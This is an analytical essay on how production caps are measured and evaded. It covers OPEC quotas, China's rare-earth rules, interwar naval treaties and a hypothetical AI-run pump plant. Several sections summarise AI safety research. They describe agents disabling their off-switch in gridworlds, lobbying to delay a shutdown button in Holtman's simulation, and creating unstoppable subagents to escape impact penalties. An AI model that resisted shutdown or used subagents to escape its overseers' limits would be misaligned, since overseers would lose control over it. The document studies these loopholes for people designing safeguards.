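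The UAE received another 300,000 barrels a day of quota in 2024, according to S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026), but its capacity grew faster. The National's *No more quotas* (2026) reports that capacity rose by nearly 40% in six years to 4.85 million barrels a day, while the quota was about 3.4 million. ADNOC also moved its target date for reaching 5 million from 2030 to 2027.

On 28 April 2026 the UAE announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. The official statement, in Aletihad's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC and OPEC+* (2026), attributed the decision to the national interest and a review of production policy and of "current and future capacity". The new assessment method cannot explain the UAE's expansion, because most of it came before the group approved the method. The UAE might well have received a larger quota under the method, so it apparently preferred having no quota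 to having a larger one.

The American and Israeli war with Iran makes the exit hard to interpret. The war began on 28 February and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers ship much of their oil. UAE output fell from 3.47 million barrels a day in February to 1.91 million in March. When the country announced its departure, it was producing far less than its quota allowed, so the quota was not limiting its output at the time. Neil Quilliam of the think tank Chatham House told The National that the exit had always been more about "timing than intent".

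Output then recovered to a record 4.1 million barrels a day in June, on the IEA's figures (Di Paola and Smith, 2026). MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC*, a Reuters report, gives OPEC's figure for September as 3.917 million, 470,000 above the quota that would have applied in May. The IEA expected 4.4 million for September. ADNOC disputes the data but has not offered its own.

Analysts disagree about the cause. Rahul Choudhary of the consultancy Rystad Energy said that leaving OPEC had clearly helped, while Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects gave more weight to the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours. The UAE could not have pumped so much without the capacity it had built under the quota. No one can know how much it would have pumped had it stayed in OPEC, with prices high and its neighbours short of oil to sell.

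### Nameplate, sustained and surge rates

If producers receive quota based on their capacity, or if an overseer wants to limit capacity directly, someone has to measure it. Engineers use several measures. The nameplate rate is what the designers say a machine or plant can produce under standard conditions. The sustained rate is what it can keep up for a long time, with normal maintenance and breakdowns. The surge rate is the most it can produce for a short time, perhaps with overtime, postponed repairs or stored parts.

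Estimates of the UAE's production capacity vary widely with the measure and the assessor. ADNOC put it at 4.85 million barrels a day and the IEA at 4.28 million. The US Energy Information Administration estimated an "effective" capacity of 4.2 million for 2025, according to ENGINE's *UAE departure slashes OPEC's global market share* (2026). If quotas were set 20% below capacity, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would be worth 520,000 barrels a day of quota.

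OPEC defines capacity strictly, as the output a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. The IEA's definition of sustainable capacity also allows 90 days, but requires only that production continue for "an extended period". The National describes spare capacity as extra output that a country can start within 30 days and sustain for at least 90, which is closer to a surge rate.

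The second hall would double the pump plant's nameplate assembly rate, from 4,000 to 8,000 pumps a month, and double its surge rate while the stored sets last. The sustained rate of the whole plant would stay at 3,000 a month because the component lines cannot supply more. A cap linked to assembly capacity would therefore reward the controller for a hall that adds nothing to long-term output. Linking the cap to the sustained rate would avoid this, but an overseer who looked only at that rate would miss the shorter breakout time.

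Stored parts can distort even a full-year measure. With 12,000 sets of parts in storage and 3,000 new sets each month, the original hall could finish 48,000 pumps in a year, an average of 4,000 a month. An assessor who accepted that average would overstate the plant's sustained capacity by a third. The assessor should exclude pumps made from old stock.

Running the whole plant at full speed for a year would measure its capacity better but would break the cap. Testing the component lines and the halls separately for a week would stay within the cap, but a week is too short to reveal most maintenance problems. Past output gives only a lower bound on capacity. OPEC+ planned to base Iran's capacity figure on its average output from August to October 2026, but this method rewards a country for pumping as much as it can in those months, which it knows in advance.

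Whoever measures capacity also has to account for the producer's incentives. A producer has reason to exaggerate its capacity when its quota depends on it, and to understate its capacity when that is capped, by leaving machines unconnected or describing them as spares.

### Infrastructure profusion

The oil producers and the pump plant's controller all gain from selling more. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI might keep building even if it wanted only a fixed number of products. He calls this infrastructure profusion, in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most of the available resources into infrastructure, at people's expense.

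*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book, describes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After the agent appears to have made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, and it values reducing even the smallest remaining doubt more than stopping.

Suppose the pump plant's controller earns 100,000 if it makes exactly 1,000 sound pumps and nothing otherwise. It assigns a 1% probability to having miscounted, and each new inspection line would cut the remaining probability by nine tenths. The first line raises its expected earnings by 900, the next by 90, the next by 9 and so on. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so a controller that pays nothing for the lines never has a reason to stop building them. If each line costs it 50, it stops after two.

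Readers in the guide's discussion objected along these lines. One cited the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people "satisfice", meaning they accept a good enough answer and move on to the next problem. The same reader argued that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and would consider whether more information was worth the effort of obtaining it. Another replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that designers could give an AI a single goal. A third pointed out that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped checking.

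Competing goals stop the building in the example because the controller also cares about spending 50, but they work only if they cover everything the infrastructure uses up. If the controller pays for inspection lines but not for the land beneath them, it will treat the land as free. Using a satisficing controller doesn't rule out the building either, because a plan with ten inspection lines may also be good enough.

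The guide suggests that short time horizons, goals that need few resources and some kinds of risk aversion would make long-term investment less attractive. It also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that predictions of domineering machines confuse intelligence with a particular male psychology, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a good reply to anyone who expects an intelligent machine to crave power, but Bostrom's agent doesn't crave power and builds only because buildings help it make paperclips.

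One participant proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, while letting the world go on as usual. The argument was that an AI that could understand the first part could understand the rest. But a paperclip is much easier to define than a world that goes on as usual, and the overseer had trouble defining even a pump. The case is a thought experiment about a very capable agent, and is weak evidence of how today's factory software would behave.

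### Formal results on resources and power

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn part of this argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into n regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

In each region, the agent chooses actions, which may need or produce resources. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may borrow resources but returns them all and produces something extra. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate more than that.

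The paper's first lemma concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region and has a plan that produces nothing there. If a cheap lunch is available using resources that the rest of the plan does not need, the agent can add it and do at least as well. For the pump plant, the region might be an empty site next door. The controller's goal doesn't depend on what stands there, so if a new hall would return the resources used to build it, building it doesn't harm that goal.

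This lemma shows only that the agent loses nothing. It gains if the new resources allow it to do something better elsewhere, and a controller that expects a permanent cap may have no such use for a hall. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan and that only the final state matters, so time spent building doesn't count against a plan. In the model, extra resources are never a burden, whereas a real hall needs heating, insurance and repairs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that treating regions as independent is not entirely realistic.

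In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power roughly as how well an agent could achieve a goal from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most goals.

For example, suppose an empty site can lead to only one outcome, while a new hall can lead to three: more pumps, a different product or the sale of the building. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be a controller's favorite, building is the best choice for three out of four controllers.

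The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent knows completely, an agent that acts optimally, and a wide and even spread of possible goals. None of these assumptions fits a factory well. The hall's cost breaks the symmetry in the example, and the designer of a plant's controller knows the controller's goal and can calculate whether building is worthwhile. Turner also argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it pursue reward, which weakens the link between optimal agents and trained ones.

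### Penalising a change in ability

The idea of power as the ability to achieve many goals also suggests a safeguard. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not actually pursue. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli set out the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). In slightly simplified notation:

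penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − β × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the agent's ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took that action and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The absolute value makes a gain in ability count as much as a loss.

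The researchers tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated mazes in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, an ordinary learning agent took the shortest route to its goal and pushed a box into a corner, where the agent could no longer retrieve it. In another, it disabled its own off-switch. The agent with the penalty did neither, even though the researchers had generated its auxiliary goals at random. A version that penalised only losses of ability still disabled the off-switch, because staying on increased what it could do.

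In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried larger environments, though these were still simple compared with a factory. The environments were based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. Agents had to create or remove certain patterns without disturbing others. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the penalised agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, though its performance fell modestly.

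Suppose the only auxiliary goal at the pump plant is to make as many sets of parts as possible next month, and β is 50,000. A new component line that takes a month to build would raise the number the plant could make from 3,000 to 6,000. The scaled penalty is 3,000 / 3,000 = 1, so the controller builds the line only if it is worth more than 50,000. The penalty would apply even if the line never made any parts.

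Maintenance also incurs a penalty, because its effect is measured against doing nothing. If skipping a repair would cut next month's capacity to 2,400 sets, the repair raises the attainable number by 600, so the penalty is 600 / 2,400 × 50,000 = 12,500. A controller that makes only the 1,000 sets the cap requires would let its spare capacity wear out, which an overseer might welcome. Once capacity had fallen to 1,000, suppose skipping a repair would reduce it to 800. The repair would then save 200 pumps worth 20,000 and incur the same penalty of 12,500, so the controller would carry it out.

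These results depend heavily on the auxiliary goal. Suppose the goal is to make as many sets as possible over ten years. A controller that does nothing this month could start the line next month and lose only 3,000 sets out of about 714,000. The penalty for starting now falls to roughly 210, which would hardly deter the controller. To catch new lines, an overseer would therefore have to choose goals with deadlines soon after a new line could start work. If the deadline came before then, the line would add no sets in time and the controller would incur no penalty for building it.

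The overseer could protect maintenance by measuring the penalty against following the approved maintenance schedule instead of against doing nothing. Scheduled repairs would then carry no penalty, and skipping them would carry one. But the controller would gain by getting upgrades onto the schedule, such as replacing each worn machine with a faster model. The penalty also relies on estimates of what the controller itself could achieve, so it may miss a production line that belongs to a subagent, a separate system that the controller creates or directs.

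## Subcontracting, outside purchase and delegated production

A controller can expand without adding machines of its own by having someone else produce for it. Ordering pumps from another firm was the second-cheapest way around the pump plant's cap. But an order is only one of several such arrangements, and a rule that covers orders may not cover the others.

### Whose count a pump falls under

The controller could buy finished pumps from another maker and resell them. It could buy intermediates, such as rotors or whole sets of parts, and finish them in its own hall. It could pay a contractor to assemble pumps from designs, castings and bearings that it supplies. Or it could set up a new producer, for example by giving a small workshop the machines and drawings it needs to start.

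To decide whether a pump counts against the plant, the overseer could ask who made it, who ordered it or who holds it.

| Arrangement | Counts if the plant made it | Counts if the plant ordered it | Counts if the plant holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying finished pumps | No | Yes | Yes, until the plant sells them |
| Buying parts to finish | Yes, once the hall finishes the pump | Yes, if the rule covers parts | Yes, and earlier if the rule covers parts |
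| Supplying a contractor | No | Yes | Only if holding means owning, not storing |
| Creating a new producer | No | No, if the new firm finds its own customers | No |

Counting by maker is the easiest to check, because a counter at the door is enough. It also works well for bought-in parts if the cap is on finished pumps, since the hall still has to finish them. But under a cap of 80,000 labour hours, bought-in parts leave a large gap, because assembling 3,000 bought sets takes only 12,000 hours.

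Counting goods toward the buyer's cap covers ordinary outside orders and contractors. The controller can avoid the rule by sending its customers to another maker and taking a commission on each sale, instead of placing orders itself. The rule can also count one pump twice, once toward the buyer's cap and once toward the supplier's, if the supplier has one.

Counting pumps by who holds them fails if the supplier ships them straight to the customer, because the plant never owns them. A firm that sells quickly can also handle any number of pumps in a year while holding few on any given day.

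None of the three rules counts the new workshop's pumps against the plant.

### Purpose and leakage

Whether an outside order defeats the cap depends on what the cap is for. If the overseer wants to protect an underground water supply, the order defeats the cap, because 2,000 pumps from another factory draw just as much water. It also defeats a cap meant to stop one firm from building up a large stock of pumps. But if the overseer wants to limit solvent fumes in the plant's paint shop, the cap still works, because the plant still paints only 1,000 pumps a month. The fumes may move to the supplier's paint shop, but the cap never protected the people there.

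When total supply is what matters, economists' idea of leakage measures how much of the cap's effect disappears:

leakage = rise in outside production / fall in capped production

The cap cuts the pump plant's output from 3,000 pumps a month to 1,000, a fall of 2,000. If other makers produce 1,500 more as a result, leakage is 75% and total supply falls by only 500. At 100% leakage, the cap moves production elsewhere without reducing it. Even at 75%, total pollution can rise if the other makers are dirtier. If each of their pumps causes 1.5 times as much pollution as one from the pump plant, the extra 1,500 cause as much as 2,250 of the plant's pumps, which is more than the cap prevented by cutting 2,000.

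Leakage doesn't show who is to blame. Customers whom the plant turns away may go to its rivals, which raises leakage even though the controller has done nothing. Conversely, a supplier might fill the controller's order for 2,000 pumps by diverting them from other customers, so outside production doesn't rise and leakage is zero. The overseer also has to estimate what other makers would have produced without the cap. If 500 of the extra 1,500 pumps would have been made anyway, leakage is 50%.

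### China's rare-earth quotas

China recently changed a production quota for rare earths to include materials bought from abroad. Rare earths are 17 chemical elements whose most valuable use is in strong magnets for motors. China limits both mining and the next stage, smelting and separation, in which plants turn ore into oxides, salts and other compounds. Separating the elements from one another can take hundreds of chemical stages, and clays in Myanmar are the largest source of the heavier ones (Sanderson, 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*).

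Chinese plants also process foreign ore. On 22 August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published measures that add imported raw material to the quota system, according to Malay Mail's *Rare earth squeeze* (2025), a Reuters report. The measures had taken effect on 28 July, and CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body, translates the full text in *中国によるレアアース採掘・レアアース製錬分離総量規制管理弁法（暫定）の制定* (2025). Article 3 applies the smelting limit to ore products from domestic mines, imports and the processing of other minerals.

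Suppose a hypothetical smelter has a quota of 10,000 tonnes and also processes 4,000 tonnes of imported material outside it. Under the new rule, it can process only 10,000 tonnes in total unless the ministry raises its quota. The quota still applies to the smelter, but the origin of the ore no longer matters, so foreign ore sent to China uses up part of a Chinese firm's quota. Trivium China (2025) gives clays from Myanmar and ore from Mountain Pass in California as examples.

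Whether a quota should count imports depends on its purpose. Leaving them out would make sense if China wanted only to conserve its own deposits, because each imported tonne spares a domestic one. But to control how much refined material reaches the market, it has to count them. The change fits this second aim better. Jamestown Foundation's *Rare Earth Regulation Shifts From Decentralized Planning to Centralized Control* argues that Beijing now worries less about shortage than about oversupply, which would weaken its bargaining power, and that firms now have a production ceiling rather than a target. RSIS's *China's Governance of Rare Earths and Its Global Implications* describes the measures as a way to make firms meet annual targets. The text of the measures supports Jamestown's reading, since it requires firms to stay within their quotas but not to use them in full.

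The measures also cover the other arrangements, at least inside China, because only firms that the ministry designates may mine or smelt. A quota holder therefore cannot legally hand the work to an unlisted contractor or start a new producer. The February consultation draft, MIIT's *稀土开采和稀土冶炼分离总量调控管理办法（暂行）（公开征求意见稿）* (2025), would have reserved quotas for the large state-organised groups and their subsidiaries, but the final text leaves the choice of firms to the ministry. Under China's Rare Earth Regulations of 2024, anyone who buys, processes or sells illegally produced rare earths can lose the goods and be fined five to ten times the illegal income.

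Each producer must report monthly and yearly on how much of its quota it has used. By the 10th of each month, it must also enter the previous month's product flows in a national traceability system. The 2024 regulations extend record-keeping to firms that make metal, recycle or export, so officials can compare what one firm says it sold with what the next says it received. The Jamestown Foundation expects this to make false figures much harder to sustain. But firms still enter the figures themselves. In CISTEC's translation, the initial fine for untruthful records is 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, while the fine for exceeding a quota is at least 1 million yuan, so a firm over its quota would risk relatively little extra by lying about it. A firm that incurs an administrative penalty under the measures also gets a smaller quota the next year.

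The new rules count imports toward the cap but, unlike the 2012 rules, do not cover recycled material. Jamestown Foundation attributes this omission to a view that the market can manage recycling. Leaving recycled material out gives smelters a reason to pass off ore as scrap. The 2024 regulations forbid recycling firms to use ore as a raw material, with fines of at least two million yuan, but an inspector who sees only the finished oxide may struggle to tell whether it came from ore or scrap.

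There is little evidence of the measures' effects. SMM's *Soaring Rare Earth Ore Imports in Jan-Feb 2026* (2026) reports that China imported about 3,014 tonnes of mixed rare-earth carbonate in those two months, 321% more than a year earlier, and 12,860 tonnes of oxides not listed separately, up 209%. These increases don't necessarily show that the measures failed, because imports from Myanmar had been unusually low a year earlier. The quota also limits processing, not purchases, so a smelter could be storing the ore. Outsiders can't compare output with the limits either, because China issued its first quotas for 2025 without the usual announcement, and The Rare Earth Observer, a trade newsletter, describes the quota as now secret. RSIS (2025) reports that illegal mining and processing continue.

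China's quota does not apply to smelters in other countries. By July 2025 the Australian company Lynas had begun separating two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, in Malaysia. The measures did not cause this, because it began before them, but any further growth there in response to a tighter quota would be leakage.

### How a subagent gets past a penalty on ability

A software controller could create another program as its new producer. Attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve, is vulnerable to this. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worked out the problem in 2020, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews his argument.

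An "indexical" measure of impact depends on what one particular agent can do. Armstrong concludes that an agent cannot avoid a penalty for losing an ability by creating a subagent, because it has still lost the ability. He also concludes that the agent can avoid a penalty for gaining an ability by giving the new ability to a subagent instead, because the penalty covers the agent's own position and actions but not the subagent's.

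In the earlier example, the pump plant's controller received a penalty of 50,000 for a component line that raised the number of sets it could make next month from 3,000 to 6,000. Suppose the controller gives the line to a subagent that ignores the controller's orders, and the penalty is based only on sets the controller itself could make. That number stays at 3,000, so the penalty is zero, even though the controller and subagent together can make 6,000.

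The designers could count sets no matter who makes them. But the penalty depends on what would happen if the controller pursued only parts. A subagent programmed to stand idle in that one situation would leave the figure at 3,000. The controller does not intend to pursue only parts, so in practice the subagent's line runs at full speed.

Delegating to a subagent works only if the controller does not control the subagent when it starts to act, since otherwise the subagent's actions would count as the controller's own. Creating the subagent must also avoid the penalty. This restricts how the subagent can behave, though Naiff and Goel report that the restrictions are loose. They add that an agent may not need a subagent, since it could persuade a person to do the work. At a factory, that person might be a supplier.

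Measures based on the state of the world avoid this problem. Naiff and Goel describe one proposal that would track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or a closing share price in Shanghai. In simplified form, with φᵢ for feature i, s for the actual state and b for the state that would have existed without the agent's influence:

impact = expected value of the largest |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|

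This formula gives the same result no matter who changed a feature. A cap on all the pumps in a region works similarly, with a single feature. However, someone has to estimate b, which poses the same difficulty as estimating how many pumps other makers would have produced without the cap. Naiff and Goel also warn that, even under a measure of this kind, an agent that gains power becomes more able to cause a large impact.

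### Holtman's second assembly line

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that can delegate production and then has to stop it. A corrigible agent does not resist when authorised people change its goals or switch it off.

The simulated agent runs a car factory. In each time step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. An electric car always earns it 1. A petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. If the agent does not lobby, they press the button at the end of step 6. It can also build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining effort on lobbying, which makes the button press 0.6 of a step earlier or later. The agent predicts the simulation perfectly and always picks the best plan. An agent with no safety design lobbies to delay the button press.

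Holtman's main remedy is a one-off payment to the agent at the moment of the press:

correction = value if the button were never pressed − value after the press

This plus what the agent can earn after the press equals what it would have earned without a press. The agent therefore gains nothing by delaying the press, and lobbying would leave it with one car fewer.

Holtman then let the agent interrupt production to build a second line that makes only petrol cars and is run by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops when the main agent signals it to, while another kind, which costs the same, never stops.

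| Agent design | Second line it built | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Repeated, to delay the press |
| Full correction | Either kind, with no preference | None |
| Full correction and a penalty for poor prospects after the press | Stoppable | None |
| 90% of the correction | Stoppable | A little |

The agent without a correction built a production line that could be stopped, because it would otherwise lose 20 in every step after the button press by making 10 unwanted petrol cars. It sent the stop signal one step early because the signal takes a step to arrive. With the full correction, the agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, so it has no incentive to lobby or to make sure its subagent can stop.

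The penalty for poor prospects restores the preference. The agent loses 10,000 in any step in which an agent with the new goals could expect to earn less than 5 in total. After the press, the main line can earn 10 a step from electric cars, but an unstoppable line would lose 20 a step, so it would trigger the penalty. The agent still waits for the press before it sends the signal, and the second line makes 10 more petrol cars in the meantime.

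Under the 90% correction, the agent's total after the press is 0.9 of the value without a press plus 0.1 of the real value afterwards. That tenth is enough to make the agent avoid an unstoppable line, but it also leaves a weak incentive to lobby for delay. With both lines running, each step before the press earns 40 and each later step earns 10, so delaying the press by a step is worth about a tenth of the difference, or 3. In the simulation the agent lobbied twice, at a cost of 2 each time, and the press was delayed by two steps. With one line the difference would have been 10 and the gain only 1 a step, so delegating production made lobbying worthwhile by raising the value of delay.

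These results show what each reward formula makes optimal in a very simple world, but they are weak evidence of how a trained system would behave. Holtman also found a gap that no design in the table closes. If the subagent builds only petrol engines, none of the agents has a reason to make sure the subagent can stop, because the reward after the press counts only complete cars and leaves out the engines, like the uncounted parts at the pump plant.

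Holtman expects that advanced agents would usually prefer subagents they can control, because their plans may change and they may want to give the subagent a different task. A penalty on ability creates the opposite incentive, because a subagent adds to an agent's ability only while that agent can command it.

### When a delegate counts as part of the controller

Holtman suggests penalising the agent for any subagent it created that can't be stopped, but notes that this would first require defining "created" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. Counting a delegate's output towards a cap requires a similar definition.

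An overseer could count all production that the controller can direct or halt. This is the obvious test, and it covers subsidiaries, most contractors and obedient subagents. But it leaves out subagents that the controller can't stop, which gives the controller an incentive to give up its ability to intervene.

A test based on creation would cover that subagent, but not an existing supplier or a person whom the controller has persuaded. It is also hard to decide how far the test should extend. Holtman imagines a hobby club that an agent starts and subsidises, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. If people press the button, the agent can end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether the agent may disband the club or has to stop the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests property rights as a starting point for setting a limit, so that the agent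 would be responsible only for what it owns. At the pump plant, the controller could avoid that limit by giving its machines away.

The overseer could instead count production that relies on the controller's money, materials, machines or designs. This would cover the workshop with the donated machines as well as an ordinary contractor. It would also cover a customer who buys a spare motor and builds a pump around it, so the overseer would need to set a minimum size.

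Suppose the overseer counts a delegate's output if the delegate meets any of these tests, and the controller gives a workshop enough equipment to make 2,000 pumps a month in return for a fee on each one. The workshop's output counts because the controller supplied the machines. If the cap is 1,000 a month, the plant would be in breach even if it closed its own assembly hall, and it could not fix this if it had kept no power over the workshop. The overseer could fine the plant, but the workshop would go on making pumps. The overseer therefore has to approve equipment transfers to delegates of this kind before they happen, much as China's ministry decides in advance who may smelt.

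## How closing one gap opens another

A rule that equipment transfers need approval is another patch, and the controller will look for whatever it doesn't cover. A patch that removes one option can also make a remaining option more attractive or create a new one. The pump plant's option table does not account for these effects, since it treats the other options as unchanged. Navies ran into them between the world wars, and so did the organisers of a war game in the early 1980s.

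### The Washington treaty of 1922

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, together called capital ships. The treaty, published by HM Stationery Office as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty set separate totals for aircraft carriers, including 81,000 tons for Japan.

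The negotiators closed several loopholes in advance. The size limits applied to any ship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a member, so a navy could not get a bigger battleship by ordering it abroad. Members also agreed not to transfer warships to foreign navies. In peacetime, the only preparation they could make for mounting guns on merchant ships was to strengthen the decks.

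The treaty did not, however, limit the total tonnage of cruisers. Each cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it could afford. This was deliberate, at least for France, which declared when it ratified the treaty that the agreed ratios did not apply to other types of ship.

The treaty also halted most new capital ships for ten years, and navies built large cruisers instead. By 1930 the United States was planning fifteen cruisers with 8-inch guns and a combined displacement of 150,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 each. Countries with long sea routes would have wanted cruisers anyway, so the limits on capital ships may not explain how many they built, but the size of the American ships is harder to explain without the treaty.

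The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward a country's carrier allowance. According to the usual account, Japan designed the light carrier Ryūjō to stay under this threshold. The next agreement closed the gap, but the treaties cannot show what Japan's designers intended.

### London, 1930

The second treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefined a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". A cruiser with a landing deck still counted as a cruiser. The negotiators evidently foresaw that countries might use such cruisers as extra carriers, because they allowed landing decks on no more than a quarter of each country's cruiser tonnage.

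The United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan also accepted limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan could have 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches, and 100,450 tons of light cruisers, with smaller guns. Because only their guns separated the two types, a light cruiser could still be as large as a heavy one.

Japan began building the four light cruisers of the Mogami class in 1931. Each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre the category allowed, and the designers planned to fit 8-inch guns later. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons each, but the design weight was about 9,500 tons and the finished ships were closer to 11,000. In 1935, Britain's Director of Naval Construction reportedly said that the Japanese must be either lying or building flimsy ships.

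Japan could lawfully build a large light cruiser with room for bigger guns, because the treaty limited only the guns a ship carried, not those it might carry later. But the tonnage Japan declared was false. A ship of 9,500 tons would have been legal if Japan had declared that weight and counted it against its allowance. A ship of 11,000 tons would have been illegal whatever Japan declared, because any warship above 10,000 tons, other than a carrier, counted as a capital ship, and Japan had agreed not to start any of those before 1937. Some of the excess weight may have been unintended, since the first ships were unstable and their welds cracked, and the repairs made them heavier.

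Japan began fitting the 8-inch guns in 1939. The limits had expired at the end of 1936, so this broke no treaty.

### A submarine tender that became a carrier

The 1930 treaty exempted naval support ships that met certain conditions, such as having no armour or torpedoes, a design speed of no more than 20 knots, and no equipment for landing aircraft on board. Taigei, a submarine tender that Japan laid down in 1933, was designed from the start for quick conversion into a carrier. The ban on preparing merchant ships for war did not cover the navy's own tenders. If Taigei met the conditions on speed and equipment, it was lawfully exempt, whatever Japan meant to do with it later. Even under the essential-character test that customs officers use, it might have counted as a tender, because without a flight deck it worked as one.

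Taigei was a form of latent output, like the pump plant's stored sets. Its planned breakout time was three months, but the conversion, which began in December 1941, took more than eleven, partly because the ship needed new engines and partly because an American bomb hit it in dock. The converted ship, renamed Ryūhō, was slow and weakly built, and the navy used it mainly for training and to transport aircraft.

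### London, 1936

The third treaty, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, addressed both of these designs. It barred new heavy cruisers, and light cruisers above 8,000 tons, until 1943. It also barred new capital ships below 17,500 tons, so a ship slightly over the cruiser limit could no longer qualify as a small capital ship.

Carriers now included ships "adapted" primarily to operate aircraft, not only those designed to do so. Members had to list their support ships every year and give four months' notice before converting a ship to a different category.

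| Gap | What navies built | Was it lawful? | Next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No total for cruisers (1922) | Cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns | Yes | Totals for cruisers (1930) |
| Carriers of 10,000 tons or less not counted (1922) | Small carriers, reportedly including Ryūjō | Yes | Carriers count at any size (1930) |
| Light cruisers as large as heavy ones (1930) | The Mogami class | The type was, the declared tonnage was not | Limit of 8,000 tons (1936) |
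| Support ships exempt even if convertible (1930) | Taigei | Yes, if it met the conditions | Notice before conversion (1936) |

The 1936 rules did not bind Japan, which had left the conference and did not sign. The treaty also dropped the limits on total tonnage, so members could build any number of the ships it allowed. A member could even return to building 10,000-ton cruisers if it judged that another country's building threatened its security.

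### Eurisko and the fuel tenders

Eurisko was a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. He used it to design fleets for *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on spaceships. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the program won the American tournaments of 1981 and 1982.

Eurisko designed two fleets, simulated a battle between them, looked for the differences that had decided it and tried again. A ship had about 50 design features with roughly ten possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The game's designers had concluded from their own mathematical model that about 20 huge ships would be best. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons.

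Much of Eurisko's advantage came from details of the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Under the fuel-tender rule described in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), each fleet had to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the battle, in ships that served as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb was to take two things that are normally separate and see what happens when they are the same, which suggested using warships as the tenders. When a ship at the front took moderate damage, it swapped places with a fresh warship from the rear. The game explicitly allowed the swap, but players had used it only in desperation, when they had little left except tenders.

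The organisers responded by slowing swaps from 1982. They also banned repairing damaged ships, because Eurisko's fleet included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. A losing player could leave that ship alone at the front, repair the rest of the fleet behind it and start the battle again.

According to Lenat, the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". His example is a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the agility of the whole fleet. He does not explain why this became worthwhile in 1982. A likely reason is that players could no longer repair a damaged ship or quickly swap it out, in which case the two patches would have led directly to the self-sinking ship.

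Eurisko's second fleet was nearly the reverse of its first, with mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general lessons about the game still held. One was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it.

Nearly all of this rests on Lenat's own account. He gives no count of loopholes before and after the changes, and he had an interest in showing that his program was resourceful. His two papers also disagree on one detail, whether the 1982 rules made the unhittable ship illegal or almost useless. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes the same cycle of design and simulation, but adapts its illustration of the program's concepts from one of the papers. Lenat did not release the source code, according to the online post *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win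 with publicly-known techniques*.

Lenat says he reviewed the results about every 12 hours of running time, removed rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credits himself with 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%. The case is therefore better evidence about a person searching with a program's help than about a program alone.

### Why patches interact

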